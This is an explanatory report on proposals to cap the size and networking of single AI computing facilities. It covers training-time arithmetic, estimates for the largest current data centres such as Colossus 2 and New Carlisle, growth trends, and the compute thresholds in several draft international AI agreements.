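# Limits on the size and internal networking of single AI computing facilities

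## What would a cap on an AI computing facility limit?

A facility cap limits how much AI computing capacity one site may hold, regardless of who owns the site or what runs there. The limit could be set in number of chips, computing speed, electric power or network bandwidth. A site here means AI chips on one property or campus that an operator runs as one installation. No treaty in force contains such a cap, though several drafts propose numbers. The drafts come mostly from researchers who fear that companies or states will build AI systems too powerful to control. They propose limits on hardware because inspectors can count chips and visit buildings, whereas software is harder to inspect.

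### What a large site contains

AI computing facilities use accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Nvidia's H100 is no longer the newest accelerator, but it is still the usual unit of comparison. Each accelerator is packaged with fast memory, 80 gigabytes on an H100. The largest models don't fit in the memory of any single chip, so engineers split them across many. The accelerators sit in servers alongside ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies, and other racks hold storage and network switches.

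Much of the rest is electrical and mechanical equipment. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes a site with three buildings on 315 acres, 120 miles of underground power cable and more than 70 miles of piping. Cooling units usually stand on the roof or beside the walls, near rows of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation. The research organisation Epoch AI looks for these features when it searches satellite images for AI data centres, according to its *Methodology*. It estimates the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power for the computing equipment alone. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and buildings, land and utility works for the rest.

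### Three tiers of network

Chips exchange data fastest within a server or rack, where short links join a small group of accelerators so tightly that software can treat them almost as one large chip. Engineers call this tier scale-up. A standard server of the H100 generation joins eight GPUs this way, as *DualPath* (2026) explains, while the newer racks at Microsoft's site join 72, at 1.8 terabytes per second. Copper wiring limits the size of the group, because carrying such fast electrical signals further takes repeaters that use a lot of power. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) therefore puts the practical limit at one rack, or about 72 to 144 GPUs. Optical links could raise that limit past 1,000.

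A more general network, called the scale-out network, connects racks across a building or campus. Each GPU in the H100-generation design has its own 400-gigabit network card, which carries 0.05 terabytes per second, a small fraction of what the links inside a new rack carry. Converge Digest reports 800 gigabits at Microsoft's newest sites. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) found that optical parts reaching between 500 metres and 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much as those reaching 50 metres, and that parts for longer distances cost more than ten times as much. Operators therefore build islands of GPUs with fast networking inside each island and slower connections between them. In one Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs, the links between eight such islands had one-seventh the bandwidth of the links within them.

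Fibre between cities forms the outermost tier. Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta over dedicated lines, as its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes. The company says in *Infinite scale* (2025) that it did this because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility.

### Training and inference

Training is the computing that sets a model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. It starts with pre-training on a vast body of text and other data, then post-training refines the result. In reinforcement learning, one form of post-training, the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. The developer Reflection started with more than one million mathematics and science tasks for reinforcement learning, then removed many that were too easy or faulty, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).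 Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do work.

Training and inference make very different demands on a network. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. In training, one working copy of the model takes up 128 H100s, and finishing in 60 days would take about 145 copies running in parallel on different portions of the data. The copies have to stay identical, so they must keep pooling the corrections each has computed, and a slow link or a dead chip can delay all of them. For inference, Meta runs each copy on 16 H100s. These copies can answer separate requests without exchanging anything, so an operator could spread them over dozens of buildings and lose little. A cap on site size would therefore limit how many inference copies run in one place, but not the total across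 all sites.

### Why anyone would cap sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale AI work as using thousands of high-end chips for several months, and argues that rules aimed at this scale can cover frontier development without intruding on smaller users. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that verification is practical at all because the chips are expensive and specialised.

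Those arguments support controlling chips, but the case for controlling *sites* also assumes that the chips for one large training run have to sit close together. In 2024, Patel and Nishball took this to be generally true because of the need for high-speed networking. If so, a limit on the site also limits the run, and the site is easy to spot. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts (MW) but may miss smaller ones.

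The number of such sites depends on where the size threshold is set. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that 13 large American sites held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when the database launched. By December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46%, with a wide margin of error, and Epoch AI cautions that many data centres under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Unlike a facility cap, Baker and colleagues' approach avoids this difficulty by counting all the chips that one entity controls, even when they are spread over many locations.

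### FLOP, FLOP/s and megawatts

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a computing job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or site. Writers sometimes confuse the two. A limit of 10^26 FLOP applies to a training run, while one of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to a machine.

An H100 reaches 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them reach about 10^20 FLOP/s. Analysts compare sites with different chips by converting their speeds into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's later B200 reaches 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so it counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI converts using speeds for 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. A treaty would have to specify 16-bit or 8-bit, since chips differ in how much faster they run with 8-bit numbers.

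Converting to electric power is rougher. 100,000 H100s need more than the 100 MW implied by the common rule of thumb of one kilowatt per chip. Patel and Nishball estimate about 150 MW before cooling, counting 700 watts for each chip, about 575 for its share of the server, and roughly a tenth more for storage, switches and other equipment. The formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives about 145 MW including cooling, assuming an efficient building.

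Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the amount of computing a megawatt supports rises over time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW for late 2028, or less than half a kilowatt each. A cap in megawatts would therefore let such a site more than double its computing speed without using more power.

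### Ceiling, declaration threshold, interconnect limit

Three different rules go by similar names, and the numbers in them can look alike.

A cap forbids any site above a given size. It applies equally to a cloud company's data centre and a weapons laboratory, and no licence or inspection can exempt a site from it.

A declaration threshold permits large clusters if the owner reports them and accepts monitoring. The United States briefly had such a rule under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which imposed reporting duties on single data centres with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s and networking of 100 gigabits per second (Fenwick, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*). President Trump revoked the order on taking office. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Any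 larger group of chips would have to be in a monitored facility, but the threshold does not limit how big that facility may be. The proposal restrains training through separate limits on total FLOP.

The mix-up is easy to make because the American order used 10^20 FLOP/s as a threshold for reporting, while the essay Keep the Future Human proposes the same number as a hard limit on how fast an AI may run. The essay also proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP on training.

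An interconnect limit restricts how fast groups of chips may exchange data, but not the size of the site. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes two designs. One locks a fixed set of chips into a pod with fast links inside and very slow links to anything outside. The other sets an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on their total bandwidth. A campus of 100,000 chips could comply with either design if its pods were small enough. The limit is meant to obstruct training, which needs constant exchange between copies of the model, without hindering inference. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that the method may quickly become less effective as engineers learn to train with less communication.

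### What a ceiling does to a training run

The time a run takes follows from a simple relation:

T = C / (N × r × u)

Here T is the time in seconds, C is the total FLOP of the run, N is the number of chips, r is the peak speed of each chip, and u is the share of that speed the run uses. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or recovering from faults, so u is below 1. Patel and Nishball give 40% as a good result for very large models at 16-bit precision.

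A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 2.6 times as much compute as the one that produced Llama 3.1 405B. A site with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization delivers about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so it would finish the run in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A site a tenth the size would take about 290 days.

| H100s on the site | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | IT power | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Most FLOP in one year |
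|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^18 | 1.5 MW | about 8 years | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 15 MW | 290 days | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 150 MW | 29 days | 1.3 × 10^27 |

The relation fits a real case reasonably well. Xu and colleagues estimate that the Llama run took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, counting six operations per parameter for each of 15.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At 40% of peak speed, finishing in 60 days would take 18,478 H100s, and Meta reported using more than 16,000. Xu and colleagues offer this comparison only as an order-of-magnitude check. The table calls for the same caution, because the percentage of peak speed achieved changes with the cluster's size and reliability.

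So a cap slows a training run on one site but does not by itself forbid it. The same authors estimate that the parameters and other training data the Llama run had to keep in memory would fit on about 102 H100s. The run used the other 18,000 or so to finish in two months, so any cap above a few hundred chips leaves a model of that size trainable in principle. A limit on total FLOP works differently because it applies however long a run takes. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, an amount the 100,000-chip site could complete in about seven hours.

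A long enough delay can still amount to a prohibition. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI considers training runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions. If developers will not wait longer than that, the last column of the table gives the effective limit on a run at one site. A cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents would then rule out another training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, while a cap of 10,000 would allow one three times as large.

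All of this assumes that the run stays on one site. But N counts chips wherever they are, and a developer with ten sites of 10,000 chips each could try to use them together. Doing so would lower u, because delays between regions can significantly slow the exchange of updates (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026, *ScaleAcross*).

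## How large are the biggest facilities now?

The largest AI site in operation is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI put it at 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, almost fifteen times the computing speed of the 100,000-chip site in the calculation above. Epoch AI's database covers 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads. These power figures are for capacity, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of that because of idle time and maintenance.

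### What is running and what is planned

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the largest campuses and the main sites in China and the Gulf. The company in brackets owns the chips, but often another company uses them. For example, Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle (Epoch AI, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*), and OpenAI uses Oracle's at Abilene.

| Site (chip owner) | Place | MW running | H100-equivalents running | MW planned | H100-equivalents planned | Plan complete |
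|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,531 | 1,824,000 | Feb 2027 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,925 | 1,746,000 | Mar 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,019,000 | Nov 2026 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | 1,022 | 1,164,000 | Jul 2028 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | – | – | – |
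| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 473 | 490,000 | – | – | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Wisconsin | 369 | 446,000 | 2,263 | 4,528,000 | May 2028 |
| Wuhu (Huawei) | China | 197 | 53,000 | 453 | 151,000 | – |
| Horinger (Huawei) | China | 170 | 81,000 | 351 | 141,000 | Feb 2028 |
| Zhangbei (Alibaba) | China | 169 | 32,000 | 169 | 32,000 | Jan 2026 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | Louisiana | 0 | 0 | 2,064 | 5,240,000 | Dec 2029 |
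| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle) | New Mexico | – | – | 1,750 | – | 2028 |
| Stargate UAE (G42) | United Arab Emirates | – | – | – | 2,000,000 | Jan 2028 |

About one in five IT power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. With an error of that size in either direction, New Carlisle could have between 740 and 1,450 MW. Company disclosures make a few figures more certain. SpaceX gave chip counts for Colossus 2 in its stock market filing. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered 618 MW across six of the eight Abilene buildings.

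Computing speed is much harder to estimate than power for the Chinese sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Alibaba's Zhangbei site had about 130,000 H100-equivalents. By September, its dataset, which Globaia (2026) republished, listed only 32,000, on the assumption that the site runs Nvidia's H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market. In November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 but changed its power estimate by only 2 MW, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

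Companies announce far more capacity than they have built. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* puts Hyperion's IT capacity at 5 GW. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 2.06 GW by the end of 2029 and found nothing running there in November 2026. Reports can also mislead by calling a campus "operational" when only some of its planned buildings are running. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that the New Carlisle campus became fully operational in October 2025, when seven of about 30 planned buildings were running on roughly 400 MW.

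Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned power. It concludes that operators will use only 25% of the planned power. That estimate looks somewhat low, since it seems to leave out the power used by sites that open below full size.

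The largest Chinese plan reported in the press is from the AI developer DeepSeek. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites unnamed sources who describe a site of about 1 GW at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia that could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. In the Gulf, the first 250,000 H100-equivalents at Stargate UAE were due to start up in December 2026, according to Epoch AI's June figures.

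### How fast the record has risen

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5 times a year. Their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. If those trends held, the leading system of 2030 would need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's summary of the work. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, so a cap would now apply mainly to privately owned systems.

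Growth since then has been at least as fast. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record speed for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grew by a factor of 3.3 each year. New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus have each held the record for a time, so the trend does not depend on one unusually aggressive builder. The November figure for Colossus 2 falls almost exactly on the June trend line. Record power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Speed has risen faster than power because newer chips compute more per watt.

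It is less clear that growth has accelerated. The June trend rests on only ten observations. When Epoch AI varied them at random within their likely errors, the estimated annual growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times, which includes the older rate of 2.5. The two studies also measure different things, because a site may hold several clusters that never work on the same job.

Epoch AI's cost estimates for nearly every site come to the same $38 billion per gigawatt, so they can only grow as fast as its power estimates and are not an independent check on them. At that rate, Colossus 2 has cost about $47 billion.

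Growth extends beyond the record-holding facilities. In Globaia's copy of the data, total IT power across all tracked sites rose from 5.3 GW to 13.3 GW in the year to September 2026.

Projects already under construction suggest that growth will slow. The largest is Fairwater Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 MW in May 2028 (*Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*). If no other site passes that figure first, the record for power will have taken about 20 months to double, and the record for computing speed about 11 months. A project that hasn't started yet could still pass it sooner if built quickly.

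### What sets the pace

Large AI data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Colossus 2 was unusually quick. Land clearing began in February 2025 beside an existing building, the first chips were running by October, and the site passed 1.2 GW within 21 months.

Electricity now limits several of these campuses more than construction does. SpaceXAI avoided the wait for a grid connection by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests the company may have chosen Mississippi because approval was faster there. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the site's own generating capacity at about 1,300 MW. The company's only grid supply in the area, 300 MW, goes to the older Colossus 1.

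Meta has built faster than it can supply power. At Prometheus, it houses many of its chips in weatherproof tents, and by August 2026 the northern tents looked complete. But each group of six tents needs its own gas plant, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, and the last group may have to wait until mid-2028. According to Cleanview, the first two plants are identical 200 MW units that Williams, a natural gas company, is building and will run for Meta. The gap is longer at Hyperion, where three of nine buildings were complete in September 2026, but Epoch AI expects no chips to run before the end of 2028, when two large gas plants should be ready. Plans for the full campus include ten gas plants with more than 7 GW of capacity, according to The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana*.

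Delays like these have made forecasts too optimistic. In June Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach a million H100-equivalents by 1 October 2026, but it had only 536,000. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that Fairwater Wisconsin would consume 3.3 GW by late 2027. The current estimate is for less power, about half a year later, though the older figure may be higher partly because it includes cooling.

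In China, the supply of chips limits the size of facilities. Nvidia cannot legally sell its most capable accelerators there, and Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with each accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028. Huawei's chips also deliver less computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that the Horinger site has 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each, compared with about 0.85 kilowatts at Colossus 2.

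Money does not yet seem to be the main limit in the United States. In August 2026 Epoch AI cited Anthropic's expansion as evidence that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Two months earlier, however, it had found that the largest builders' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations.

### Which sites each ceiling would catch

The effect of a cap depends heavily on how high it is set. The next table applies three possible caps to the 99 tracked sites. Its second column assumes chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2.

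| Ceiling on IT power | H100-equivalents allowed | Tracked sites over it | Power above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 12,000 | nearly all in operation | at least 14.7 GW (94%) |
| 100 MW | 118,000 | at least 27 | at least 5.8 GW (37%) |
| 1 GW | 1.18 million | 2 | 0.28 GW (2%) |

The minimum figures in the last column come from simple arithmetic. If all 99 sites ran at exactly 100 MW, they would total 9.9 GW, so at least 5.8 GW of the present 15.7 GW must be at sites larger than 100 MW.

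Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle exceed 1 GW, and both passed it in October or November 2026. Prometheus, Hyperion, Fairwater Wisconsin and Stargate New Mexico should join them by the end of 2029. Whether Abilene exceeds 1 GW depends on whether the definition includes cooling. It has 824 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling would put the whole facility between 990 and 1,150 MW. Prometheus is spread along an entire business park and includes buildings that belong to other companies, so an inspector could reasonably treat it as several sites.

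Seventeen tracked sites have published operating figures above 100 MW. They include the first ten in the table of campuses, Amazon's site at Canton, Mississippi (284 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site*), and Meta's at Jeffersonville, Indiana (178 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Jeffersonville*). Another ten sites, including Colossus 1 and Microsoft's at Goodyear, must also exceed 100 MW given their computing speed in June, since even the most efficient of the seventeen needs about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The true count is probably well above 27.

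Four of the seventeen are in China: Wuhu, Horinger, Zhangbei and a site at Ulanqab that the company Envision runs. All four have fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a ceiling set at that number would not affect them, but a ceiling of 100 MW would. For an American operator, the two ceilings are nearly the same.

A ceiling of 10 MW would affect many sites that are not in the database, which mostly omits those planned for less than about 100 MW. One of the smallest entries in Globaia's copy is a SpaceXAI cluster that occupies part of a shared building in Atlanta and uses 17 MW to run 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older chips.

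### Freeze, rollback or headroom

A freeze at today's maximum would set the ceiling at 1,246 MW. No operator would have to remove chips, but the planned expansions of Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Fairwater Wisconsin would have to stop short, as would Hyperion and Stargate New Mexico. Every other operator could keep building up to the ceiling. If all 99 sites reached it, they would hold 123 GW, almost eight times the present total, so a freeze on the largest site would still leave AI computing a lot of room to grow. The ceiling would also depend heavily on the date of the agreement. In early October 2026 the maximum was 946 MW. At a ten-month doubling time, each month of negotiation raises the ceiling by about 7%, and builders who expect a freeze have a reason to hurry.

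A rollback would make operators dismantle or move working equipment. With current chips, the largest site allowed under a 100 MW ceiling would be about as fast as Colossus 1 was when it opened in September 2024. SpaceXAI would have to split Colossus 2 into 13 sites, or 125 under a 10 MW ceiling. Splitting a campus by building would not always meet the 100 MW ceiling, because a single building at Abilene takes 103 MW and the first one at Fairwater Wisconsin takes 369 MW.

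A ceiling above everything built is much easier to agree to, since at first it costs nobody anything. How long it stays that way depends on growth:

t = D × log₂(L / S)

Here t is the time until the largest site reaches the ceiling L, D is the doubling time and S is the current size of the largest site. The table starts from 1,246 MW in December 2026 and compares the recent doubling time of ten months with the 20 months that current construction implies.

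| Ceiling | Reached if power doubles every 10 months | Reached if power doubles every 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GW | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| 5 GW | August 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 10 GW | mid-2029 | end of 2031 |

The slower column is more believable for the 2 GW ceiling, because no site now under construction is due to reach that size before 2028. The later dates are less certain, since builders could still start and finish new campuses before then. A ceiling on computing speed would bind sooner than one on power. At recent growth rates, facilities would reach ten times the present record in about 23 months measured in H100-equivalents, and in about 33 months measured in megawatts.

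## Who has proposed limits, and at what level?

Most of the proposed numbers are either sizes at which monitoring or licensing begins or limits on individual AI systems, rather than caps on the size of a site. The limits on AI systems restrict how fast one may run or how much computing may go into training it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found numerical limits in four. The other four focus on verification and leave the limits unspecified.

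One of the four, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP but sets no level for computing speed. The other three set one: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The table converts their levels into H100s at 16-bit speed. It then gives the power needed, first at 1.5 kilowatts per H100 and then at the 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent that Colossus 2 needs with newer chips.

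| Proposal | Level | H100s | IT power, H100s | IT power, newer chips | Rule above the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 24 kW | 14 kW | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 150 kW | 85 kW | Licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 0.85 MW | Reporting, and regular remote permission for the chips |
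| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 15 MW | 8.5 MW | Prohibited |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 150 MW | 85 MW | Prohibited for any single AI system |

### Monitoring from 16 chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their draft in November 2025. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until someone can build it safely. Under their draft, any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a facility that its government has declared to an international technical body. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of their locations, chip types, serial numbers and network links, and would have to update it every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

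The draft allows a declared site to be any size but bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only methods on an approved list. People may keep using existing models, including much larger ones, but may add no more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training to them. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

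Owners of smaller clusters would not have to declare them, but they would break the agreement if they networked several together to exceed the limit, rotated chips between sites to avoid monitoring, or used them for banned training.

Eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips exceed the limit, and a rack of 72 has about ten times the permitted computing speed. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

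Scher and colleagues also consider phasing the rule in. Governments might declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. Inspectors could then start with the sites that are easiest to find, but a dishonest government would have more time to hide chips.

### Where the number 16 comes from

The line follows from the limits on training. With 8-bit numbers an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then deliver:

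16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Dividing each training limit by this speed gives the time an unmonitored cluster would need to reach that limit. The last column repeats the calculation for 64 chips, a number that comes up in the dispute below.

| Amount of computing | FLOP | 16 H100s | 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 7.3 days | 1.8 days |
| Ban on further training of older models | 10^23 | 73 days | 18 days |
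| Ban on all training | 10^24 | 2 years | 6 months |
| Largest runs in late 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 years | 250 years |

So the owner of 16 chips could pass the monitoring threshold in a week without anyone noticing. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. Reaching the threshold for the main ban would take two years, which they consider impractical. Using 16-bit numbers would double all the times in the table.

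The 16-chip line does much less to protect the post-training limit. Sixteen chips reach 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks. Developers have already released the parameters of many strong models, so someone could download one small enough to fit on the cluster and modify it beyond the legal limit in less than three months. Halving the line to eight chips, which Scher and colleagues say may become necessary, would extend that time to about five months.

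Scher and colleagues had practical reasons for not setting the threshold below 16 H100s. Very few individuals own that many, and nobody would exceed it by accident with a few old games consoles. Small clusters are also hard to find. The researchers expect inspectors to have little trouble finding sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They admit that enforcing a 16-chip threshold would be challenging, but chose it because their training limits require one about that small.

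The 16-chip line also depends on a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the line would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they would restrict the research instead.

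### The case for 64 chips

A reader of the online summary objected that the line seemed a bit too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 16-bit speed and 50% use, 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match that, much longer than any likely ban. Since runs of that size had caused no catastrophe, the reader argued, an agreement could safely permit anything that falls short of them. Suppose that better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, and that an unmonitored cluster should still need about 50 years to produce a frontier model. The line could then be about 64 chips:

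5 × 10^26 / 10 / (64 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 1.6 × 10^9 seconds, or 50 years

The authors replied that most of the disagreement comes from the training limit. They want to cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, 500 times lower than the reader's starting figure. They also recommended counting 8-bit operations, which would reduce the reader's figure of 50 years to 25.

Their arithmetic is sound given a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because 64 chips would reach it in six months. It is less clear whether the limit is too strict. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It also says that a run at the limit would cost only around a million dollars, and that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much computing. MIRI justifies the low limit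 on the grounds that nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take, and that algorithms will have improved by the time any agreement starts.

The weakest part of the reader's case is the assumption about algorithms. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a tenfold gain takes about two years, not 50, so a 64-chip limit would need an effective research ban as much as a 16-chip limit does. Another reader gave a better argument for the 64-chip limit: a frontier model would not fit in the memory of so small a cluster. Even Llama 3.1 405B would need the memory of about 102 H100s, so a secret frontier run on 64 chips would be harder than the arithmetic implies. But memory would not prevent the training of smaller models, which improve as algorithms do.

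### Licences and a possible ceiling

*A Narrow Path* aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would require developers to have a licence above 10^25 FLOP of training or 10^17 FLOP/s of computing speed, and would prohibit anything above 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s.

The lower pair also appears in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal for national law from ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan. The proposal makes clear that the speed threshold applies to facilities. Cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s, would need a "compute licence", and to keep it they would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. The licence is meant to stop anyone from using large amounts of computing for unregulated AI development, and it would not limit the size of a data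 centre.

It is less clear what the 10^19 FLOP/s prohibition applies to. Koopmanschap and Barten put it in the same row as Aguirre's 10^20, which limits AI systems, not sites. Since the plan's licence covers data centres, its prohibition probably does too. If so, it is the only true facility cap in the three proposals. The limit equals about 10,000 H100s, so a facility cap at that level would forbid nearly every operating site in Epoch AI's database. Colossus 2 has almost 150 times that much computing power.

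In each pair, the speed limit would slow down a developer who ignored the training limit, as long as the run stayed on one site. A data centre running at 10^17 FLOP/s would take 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years, to reach 10^25 FLOP, and one running at 10^19 FLOP/s would take equally long to reach 10^27. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, each would need about eight years.

One reader of the *A Narrow Path* summary said its main weakness was assuming that regulating large data centres can stop algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues also worry that algorithms would keep improving under such limits, so they would restrict research as well as chips.

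### A speed limit for each AI system

Aguirre proposes starting with hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the computing that goes into any AI output, including training, and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a running AI system uses computing. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define this rate as the computing behind each new output divided by the time since the previous output. For a single model running steadily, this rate is roughly the computing speed of the cluster it runs on.

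A site with a million H100s could therefore run ten separate systems, each at the limit. The operator could not evade the rule by splitting one system into ten parts that work together, because Aguirre counts connected models and software as a single system. The speed limit doesn't cover training either. At 40% of peak speed, the same site could legally complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about a month.

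Aguirre's lower level, 10^18 FLOP/s, comes closer to a rule about facilities. The Keep the Future Human appendices say that chips in a fast-networked cluster above that speed should need regular permission to continue computing from a remote "governor" that receives data on their use. Companies would also have to report the computing behind any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s. Reaching that speed at 16-bit precision would take about 440 B200s, so the figure of 100 presumably assumes lower precision.

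Aguirre intends these limits to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He calls total computing a "very imperfect" proxy for what an AI can do, but prefers it because regulators can measure it. He concedes that a limit would have to be quite low to stop AI capable of serious social disruption, and that it would become less effective as chips and algorithms improved. Under his plan, an international agency could lower the limits to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if developers could prove their systems safe.

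Aguirre's speed limits support his training limits less than the speed limits in *A Narrow Path* support its training limits. At full speed, a 10^18 FLOP/s cluster reaches 10^25 FLOP in 116 days, while a cluster at the licence threshold in *A Narrow Path* takes 3.2 years. He relies more on metering the chips than on keeping clusters small.

### A treaty without a site limit

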